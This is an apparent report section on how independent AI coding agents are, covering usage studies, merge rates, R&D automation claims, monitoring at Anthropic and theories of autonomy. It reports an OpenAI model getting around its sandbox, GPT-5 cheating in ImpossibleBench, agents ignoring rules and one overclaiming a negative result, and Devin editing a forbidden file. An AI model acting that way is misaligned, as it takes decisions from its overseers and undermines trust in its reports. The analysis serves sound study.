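In the *Ambig-SWE* experiment, by contrast, agents mostly didn't ask questions unless their instructions told them to. That experiment used different models and settings, and the harness may explain some of the difference. Claude Code has a plan mode that makes the agent present a plan before it edits anything, and Anthropic acknowledges that such features may affect how often the agent stops. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. For example, an agent could ask the developer to choose between two ways of storing the counts but never ask how many machines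 she has.

### Limits of the records, and later evidence

Both studies come from Anthropic and use its own models as classifiers. Nobody reads the transcripts, so errors are hard to find. Anthropic did compare the June classifiers with other records. For example, over 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. That supports the labels for kinds of work, but it doesn't test whether the labels for who made a decision are correct.

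The June study also excludes runs in which a user gives a single prompt without a conversation, and runs that other software starts automatically. Anthropic says this non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. An agent has nobody to consult during such a run, so it may make more of the planning decisions than the 30% or so it makes in conversation. But a company that builds an agent into an automated process may have decided most of the plan in advance.

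Anthropic has since let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. One group, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations while Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted its output. Over half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo.

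The three-quarters figure is close to the 70% in the June study, but it counts conversations instead of decisions, and many of the conversations had nothing to do with code. The outside groups chose their own questions and can publish results that Anthropic finds inconvenient. But they relied on Claude to answer those questions about each conversation, so a systematic bias in how Claude reads them could affect their results too. METR is using the same program to estimate how much time coding agents save, but has only preliminary results.

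### Who accepts the finished work

Someone still has to decide whether to merge the result, however the person and the agent divided the earlier decisions. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 pull requests that agents had written for 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. The projects merged 77% of them, compared with about 85% of pull requests by people.

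| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% | 84% |
| Codex | 6,057 | 90% | 74% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% | 64% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% | 60% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% | 43% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for how readily each project accepts changes. Codex has the highest merge rate before the adjustment and Claude Code has the highest after it, probably because many of Codex's pull requests went to projects that merge almost everything. The adjusted difference between the two isn't statistically significant. A ranking of agents by raw merge rate can therefore reflect differences between projects as much as differences between agents.

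Merge rates also changed little as projects gained experience with agents. They were 65% in the first quarter of a project's time using agents and 68% in the last quarter, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Individual cases show some of the reasons reviewers object. In the instructor project, Devin violated a constraint by changing a file it shouldn't have touched. The reviewer told it to leave the file alone, found some of the changes still in the next version, and merged the work only after Devin had undone them. In another project, Kiln, a broad Codex pull request missed part of its goal and stayed open for about five weeks. A developer fixed a lot of it, especially the user interface, but finally closed it because it was still incomplete. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show which objections are most common. Maintainers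 who reviewed patches for a METR experiment gave similar reasons and also complained about style.

It is harder to tell how carefully anyone reviewed accepted work. A narrower Codex pull request in Kiln, which changed how the project runs its tests, passed 14 automated checks and was merged within about a day, with no recorded discussion by human reviewers. Someone may have read it closely without commenting. Li and colleagues found that projects reviewed and merged Codex's pull requests faster than those written by people, and they question how thorough those reviews were.

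They also describe a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without agents in three years. A reviewer who did nothing else for three eight-hour days would have less than nine minutes for each. But the agents' changes tended to be structurally simpler, which would make them quicker to check.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, and traced later bugs back to the changes that caused them. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Reviewers had already rejected the worst of the agents' work, so the result reflects the combined work of agents and reviewers.

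Reviewers may have trouble keeping up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, which the company considers an example of Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the total time that a part of the work takes, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing the code takes 60% of the time for each change and review takes the other 40%. If agents write the code ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 2.2 times faster. Even if they wrote it instantly, the process would be only 2.5 times faster. Any further gain has to come from faster review, so a team in a hurry has a reason to read less of the code or to have another model read it.

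### How AI companies rate their own automation

AI companies also use coding agents to develop new models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of this research and development (R&D) their agents do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each:

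| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates by doing large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads by doing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works with little or no human involvement |

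The overnight work on the rate limit would be level 4. The agent "leads" in this sense even though the developer chose the goal, set the constraints, and will decide whether to merge. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a level 5 system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. For the web service, the agent would have to notice the slow responses, come up with the idea of a limit, and deploy it.

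Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work (level 4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. At least 64% was therefore at level 3, where people direct the agent closely. Level 4 doesn't require Claude to choose any of the research, though the headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could give the impression that it chooses a quarter of it.

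Epoch AI calls its ratings on the scale "quite subjective". The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as close direction by a person, and two raters could easily disagree about that. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come only from inconsistent ratings, but the exact share is less certain.

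Supervision at this scale also relies heavily on software. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it blocked about one in every 47,000 agent decisions, out of more than a billion. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Staff also supervise the agents they start themselves, but they can't be reading most of what those agents do.

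OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output, but output is a weak guide to who decides, since a person can set a priority in one sentence and an agent may need thousands of words of code to act on it.

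The agents also need help with execution. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. That is hard to reconcile with an intern who can work alone for days, but OpenAI's definition includes human direction and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

Use of the agents is also very uneven. The median member of OpenAI's research organization uses a little over $600 worth of computing a day on agents, while the top tenth use more than $7,000. According to Fortune (2026), a few people seem comfortable running many agents, but most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. Overall figures such as OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work therefore depend heavily on a minority of its staff.

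Both companies are reporting on themselves, and outsiders have found weak support for at least one earlier self-assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could sample the work rated level 4 and compare what a person asked for at the start with what the agent decided along the way.

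## Whether delegated work is independent operation

Nobody watches an agent that works on the rate limit from 11 p.m. until morning, but the developer chose its goal and will accept or reject its work. One person might say that the agent operates independently and another that it only carries out an order, and both could be right if they mean different things by "autonomy".

### Senses of autonomy

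In robotics, autonomy usually means the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. In this sense, an agent that runs unattended overnight is highly autonomous no matter whose goal it pursues. Feng and colleagues based their five user roles on this sense. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even an agent at their top level is working on somebody else's request.

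Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines autonomy differently. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it has perceived and learned. A robot vacuum that follows a fixed route lacks autonomy in this sense even if it cleans an empty house for years, while one that learns where dirt collects has some. The coding agent is a mixed case because it learns how this service works from the files and failing tests, but its programming skill comes from training before the run. Whether that training counts as the agent's own learning or its designer's prior knowledge is debatable, since the company chose the training but didn't write down what the model learned from it.

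In a third sense, an autonomous agent has goals of its own. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, give formal definitions, which in simplified form are:

object = a set of possible actions + a set of attributes

agent = an object + at least one goal

autonomous agent = an agent + at least one motivation

Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as all or nothing, depending on whether an agent has motivations as well as goals. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and it can be someone else's. Even a cup is an agent while it holds a person's coffee, because it serves that person's goal. A motivation is a desire or preference that can produce goals and doesn't derive from anything further. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno class ordinary programs as agents, and the programmers who give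 them their goals as autonomous agents.

The overnight agent seems to fail this test, because its goal came from the developer. But Luck and d'Inverno's own example of a factory robot makes the test less clear. The robot has motivations for achievement, "hunger" and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tires to cars, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its power runs low. They call this robot autonomous, although somebody must have designed its motivations. A coding agent's training may similarly give it a general tendency to finish tasks, which then produces goals such as installing a missing package. If a built-in tendency is enough to make the robot autonomous, it seems to be enough for the coding agent too.

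Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, treats autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from someone, for a particular goal, in a particular context. The coding agent can be autonomous from the developer when it decides how to store the counts, but not when it needs her password. Castelfranchi also separates "executive" autonomy from goal autonomy, which he considers the complete form. In this report, execution autonomy is the freedom to choose the means to an objective that someone else set, and goal autonomy is the freedom to form, reject or revise the objective.

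Philosophers have usually required more for autonomy than coming up with one's own goal. Immanuel Kant held that a will is autonomous when it follows a law that it gives itself through reason, so someone who merely follows their own appetites isn't autonomous. For Harry Frankfurt, autonomy depends on whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. An addict who hates their craving acts on their own desire, but not freely. By either standard, an agent that came up with its own goal wouldn't be autonomous for that reason alone, and no one could tell from a log of its commands whether it endorsed the goal.

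### Open and closed delegation

A person who hands over a task can leave almost nothing or a great deal undecided. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, represent a task as a pair

τ = (α, g)

where α is an action and g is the result it should bring about. In closed delegation, the person specifies the action completely, as in "replace line 40 of this file with this text". In open delegation, she specifies only the result or a broad kind of action, as in "stop any one client from making the others wait". Most requests to coding agents fall somewhere in between.

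A person can also let the agent decide whether to act at all. If a developer writes "add a limit if heavy clients are causing trouble", the agent has to decide what counts as trouble.

Open delegation isn't just laziness. The person delegating often doesn't know enough about the situation to specify the action. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* makes a related point, arguing that a helpful delegate must often go beyond the literal request. Suppose the developer asks for a separate counter in the memory of each machine, forgetting that this triples the limit. Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help include these possibilities:

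- Literal help: the agent adds the counters as requested.
- Overhelp: it adds the counters and also a page that shows each client's usage.
- Critical help: it achieves the limit she wants in another way, by keeping one shared count in the database.
- Hyper-critical help: it finds that a slow database query is what makes everyone wait, and fixes the query without adding a limit.

An agent may set aside a developer's request to serve an interest she didn't mention. She might be delighted or furious, but the agent is still serving her interests. Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out cases in which a delegate has goals of its own, and study conflicts that come from its willingness to help. An agent can therefore have wide discretion, and even disagree with its instructions, without pursuing anything for itself.

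The person also has to decide who checks the result. She can check it herself, leave that to the agent or a third party, or have nobody check. In Codex's goal mode the agent checks its own work, while in Claude Code a smaller model does. An agent that is free to choose how to do the work therefore may not be the one that decides when it is finished.

### The case against independence

The case against calling the overnight run independent is that a person started it, set its success criterion and can stop it. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, similarly describes the field as moving toward "bounded autonomy inside engineered control loops", in which people state the outcomes, constraints and acceptable evidence, and agents write and repair the code. De La Cruz's description is an interpretation of research papers and public statements by prominent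 figures, so it is better evidence of how people in the field describe the work than of how they do it.

Who starts the work is weak evidence of whether an agent operates independently. A script that deletes old files every Sunday starts without a request, but nobody would call it independent for that reason. A doctor waits for patients to come in but then exercises a great deal of independent judgment. Stronger evidence would be an agent deciding for itself whether anything needs doing. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem and argues that current agents mostly work out what to do and how to do it after someone or something has given them a task.

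The agent's lack of its own success criterion is a better reason to deny that it operates independently. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the idea that living things have standards of their own because they have to keep themselves alive. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, so success and failure matter to it whether or not anyone is grading it. People specify a language model's goals in advance, and it has no such stake in meeting them, so the agent would lose nothing if the rate limit failed completely.

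This is a good argument against goal autonomy, but not against execution autonomy. A student taking an exam doesn't set the passing mark either, but still works out the answers alone. The paper also claims that language models can't evaluate their outputs without external signals. That seems too strong for current agents, which can often find faults in code by reading it, although their judgment is unreliable and the standard they apply came from people.

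Ferreira classifies an agent as delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning that the agent is authorized to act on that person's behalf and the person can revoke the authorization. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is therefore delegated. An agent without a mandate is autonomous even if its goals originally came from outside, as with a program that learns a game by playing against itself. The program's owner can still shut it down, but the power to stop an agent is a matter of control and doesn't show where its goals came from.

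Ferreira therefore agrees with Luck and d'Inverno that an ordinary coding agent isn't autonomous, but for a different reason. The two tests give different results for the game-playing program, which has no mandate but got its goal from its designers. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, so the choice between the tests depends on what someone wants to know. The mandate is more useful for deciding who is responsible, while the origin of the agent's goals is more useful for deciding whether it might pursue other goals.

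### The case for independence

Working toward a goal that someone else chose doesn't by itself rule out independence. An employee who designs a bridge for an engineering firm works toward a goal that the firm and its client chose, but most people would still say she works independently if nobody supervises her. She may, however, have other kinds of independence that a coding agent lacks.

Agents also form goals while they work. To make the limit hold across three machines, the coding agent may adopt the goal of adding a database table, which the developer never mentioned. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes agents from other autonomous systems by their ability to develop new goals while pursuing given ones. These new goals can include tasks, though, and a coding agent creates new tasks for itself many times a night, so this ability alone does not show much independence.

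A better test is whether the new goal would persist if the original one disappeared. Castelfranchi classifies goals discovered through planning as instrumental and says that a means gets its value from its end. If the developer cancels the rate limit, the agent no longer has a reason to add the table. If it added the table anyway, the cause might be a message that arrived late or a tendency to finish whatever it starts. The new goal would be evidence of goal autonomy only if it persisted without the original one and no such explanation applied.

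The agent makes real choices even when someone else sets its goals, such as whether refused requests count toward the limit. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) allows an autonomous agent to receive external input as long as it remains the primary decision-maker. It contrasts this with trading programs, which act quickly and in large numbers but rigidly execute a firm's strategy without deciding anything themselves. The coding agent clearly differs from those programs, but whether it is the primary decision-maker depends on which decisions matter most. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, users made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions.

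Choosing the means is also harder to distinguish from choosing the objective when the objective is vague. With "limit each client to 100 requests a minute", the agent chooses only the means. With "keep the service fair to everyone", it has to decide whether fairness means an equal allowance for each client, a larger one for clients who pay more, or priority for whoever has waited longest. These are different ideas of what fairness is, not just different ways to achieve it. The agent didn't choose to pursue fairness, but it decided much of what the developer's goal means. Vague instructions can therefore give an agent some control over the objective, even if nobody intended this.

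### Whether an agent is like an employee

An employee can refuse a task, ask for different terms or quit, which the comparison with a coding agent has to account for. Castelfranchi's theory of goal adoption explains why this matters. Person X adopts a goal from Y when

X has the goal p because X believes that Y has the goal p

and keeps it for only as long as Y does. X also needs a motive for adopting it. Adam Smith's baker makes bread for customers because he wants their money, and an employee finishes the firm's bridge partly because she wants her salary. She can pursue the firm's goals and still have goals of her own, which gave her a reason to take the job and may later give her a reason to leave. Castelfranchi distinguishes this from a goal that somebody writes into a system from outside, leaving it no real choice.

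Castelfranchi and Falcone observe in *Founding Autonomy* (2004) that joining an organization limits an agent's autonomy but may also provide powers and resources that expand it. The engineer can't choose which bridge to build, but the firm gives her a budget and a staff. Similarly, a coding agent gains more ways to act when a developer gives it tools and access to the repository. This increases its execution autonomy, but its goal still comes from the developer.

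Coding agents can also decline work, but only some of these cases resemble an employee's refusal. When an agent stops because the task is impossible, for example because two tests contradict each other, it is reporting a problem with the task. An agent may also refuse to write malicious software because the company that made it trained it to refuse. It is then autonomous from the user for that request, in Castelfranchi's relational sense, but it may only be following the company's wishes instead of the user's.

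An employee's conscience also comes partly from other people. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge may be applying a rule she learned at university, but we would still call the refusal hers. So the outside origin of a rule can't be the whole difference between her and a language model. She can also reconsider the rule, weigh it against her career and accept the consequences of following it. It isn't clear whether a language model does anything similar, and its refusal would look the same either way.

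Asking a question shows even less independence. When an agent asks whether "client" means a user account or a network address, it returns a choice to the developer. When it warns that a limit of 100 would lock out her largest customer and proposes 200, it comes closer to renegotiating, because it is trying to change the objective. But the developer can say no, and the agent has nothing to bargain with. An employee can make continued work conditional on the answer, whereas if an agent declines, the developer can reword the request, start a new session or switch to another model within minutes.

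That difference in bargaining power doesn't settle the matter either. Some workers can't realistically quit, perhaps because they would lose a visa or a home, but they still have their own goals. The ability to refuse is useful evidence of having other goals, but it isn't the same as having them. The employee comparison shows that an agent can work independently on an objective someone else set. To show that it also has goal autonomy, someone would need evidence that it has its own reasons for accepting the objective, and an overnight run without errors doesn't provide that evidence.

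An agent's ability to decline a task still matters in practice, whether or not declining is an act of will. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less when the harness let it end the run and ask for human help.

### Six questions about a piece of delegated work

Arguments about independence are easier to settle when people ask about particular powers. The table lists six questions about four common arrangements. The port translates an existing program into another programming language without changing what it does, and the program's old tests check the result. The orchestrator takes its jobs from a backlog, a team's list of pending work.

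| | Autocomplete | Goal-mode run | Port checked by existing tests | Orchestrator with a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The programmer, by typing | The developer, then the harness for each new turn | The developer | The orchestrator, from jobs that people have listed |
| Who chooses the means? | The programmer, from suggestions | The agent, within the constraints | The agent, within what the old program does | The agents |
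| Who sets subgoals? | The programmer | The agent | The agent | The orchestrator and its agents |
| Who judges completion? | The programmer | A model, then the developer | The old tests, then a reviewer | Tests and reviewing agents, with people for exceptions |
| Who may revise the objective? | The programmer | The developer | The developer | The team, unless it lets agents edit the backlog |
| Who answers for failure? | The programmer | The developer | The developer | The team that set it up |

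These are typical answers, and changing the settings can alter any of them. For example, if the orchestrator has to wait for approval before each job, a person is once again the one who starts each job.

The port shows why the amount of code is a poor guide to independence. An agent might translate 100,000 lines over several days and choose the order of the work, the new file structure and the tools, but the old program already determines almost everything users will notice. A two-line change to the rate limit could involve more decisions about what the software should do. The port also has an unusually good criterion, because the tests existed before the agent began and record what the old program did, including any bugs people depend on. When the tests don't cover a behavior, the agent still has to decide whether a strange result is a bug or intended.

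The orchestrator comes closest to independent operation, mainly because nobody has to be present when a job begins. The team still decides what goes on the backlog, unless agents can add jobs themselves. Suppose a monitoring agent notices slow responses and adds "limit heavy clients" to the backlog, and another agent carries it out. No person has asked for a limit, and if the change passes all its tests, nobody may learn of it until a customer complains. Even so, the agents are working within a standing instruction to keep the service running well. Ferreira would say that the team is still the principal, the party on whose behalf the agents act, although each agent received its job from another agent.

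The last question has much the same answer in every column. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi explains that an organization that delegates work also passes on resources and some of its responsibility or duty. A manager can hold an employee responsible because the employee can explain herself, lose her job or face a lawsuit. A coding agent can produce an explanation, but it has no job or money to lose. Answering for a failure is also different from repairing it. Even if software restored the old version without help, a person would still have to explain to a paying customer why the service refused the customer's requests.

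### Research without an automatic criterion

In the table's last three columns, tests or a reviewing model can judge whether the work is complete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work for which no test exists. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it expects.

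The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the results as conference reviewers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. People intervened three times, to work around a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for more readable writing.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers still rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

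The delegation was very open. The agents chose the hypotheses, data and experiments, and had far more freedom over the means than the rate limit allows. The results suggest that they couldn't use that freedom well, even though they could carry out nearly every individual step. A developer can use a setting to give an agent execution autonomy, but not the judgment to use it.

The agents also had to decide when their work was good enough. Each could send its draft to a reviewing model that saw only the paper, and in about fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that human experts found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and didn't treat the rejections as a reason to start over. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The reviewer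 may not have been a good judge, though, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

After its early detectors failed, the agent working on the second question changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agent seems to have revised its own objective, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may have led to the change, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain. A human researcher can also turn a failed project into a negative result if the evidence supports it. Here it didn't, since one of the original authors called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The simplest explanation is that the agent gave up on the harder part of its objective and kept working on the part it could still finish.

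Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a persistent goal and an outer loop that restarted the agent if it stopped early. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. A goal mode can keep an agent working without helping it choose worthwhile experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Even so, the result fits an earlier experiment by the same group, in which an agent built and released an iPhone app without such trouble. It is much easier to check whether an app works than whether a research finding is worth publishing.

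### When an agent breaks a constraint

Agents sometimes break rules while pursuing the goals people gave them. For example, an OpenAI model got around its sandbox to post a pull request. Getting around the sandbox was forbidden, but the model was still following the benchmark's instructions and had not chosen a goal of its own.

Some broken constraints don't involve a choice of means. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore, although they had acknowledged the exploration rules early on. Neither violation obviously helped them, and a conference would have rejected the papers for their length alone. The researchers attribute the violations to instructions fading from the agents' working context over a long run. They found no attempts to hide or misrepresent results to support a better-looking conclusion, and the agents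 gave up more marketable claims when their experiments didn't support them.

An objective includes its constraints, so an agent that ignores one is pursuing only part of the objective. If the developer forbids migrations on the production database and the agent runs one to get the rate limit working, it takes a decision away from her, and she has good reason to treat that as serious. But it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing any goal other than a working rate limit.

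The agent would show signs of a different goal if, for example, it damaged the rate limit to achieve something other than the assigned task, kept pursuing an outcome after she had cancelled the task that explained it, or worked toward the same unrequested outcome across many unrelated tasks. A single run rarely provides such evidence, because a long chain of odd actions can still be an attempt to finish the assigned job. Investigators would need to change the assigned goal, keep the same opportunity to break the rule, and see whether the agent's behavior changed.

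The developer's production database needs the same protection in either case, but what she should do afterwards depends on why the agent acted as it did. If it took a forbidden shortcut to her goal, a test database and a clear way to stop and ask may remove its reason to do so again. An easier route to her goal wouldn't help if the agent was pursuing something else.
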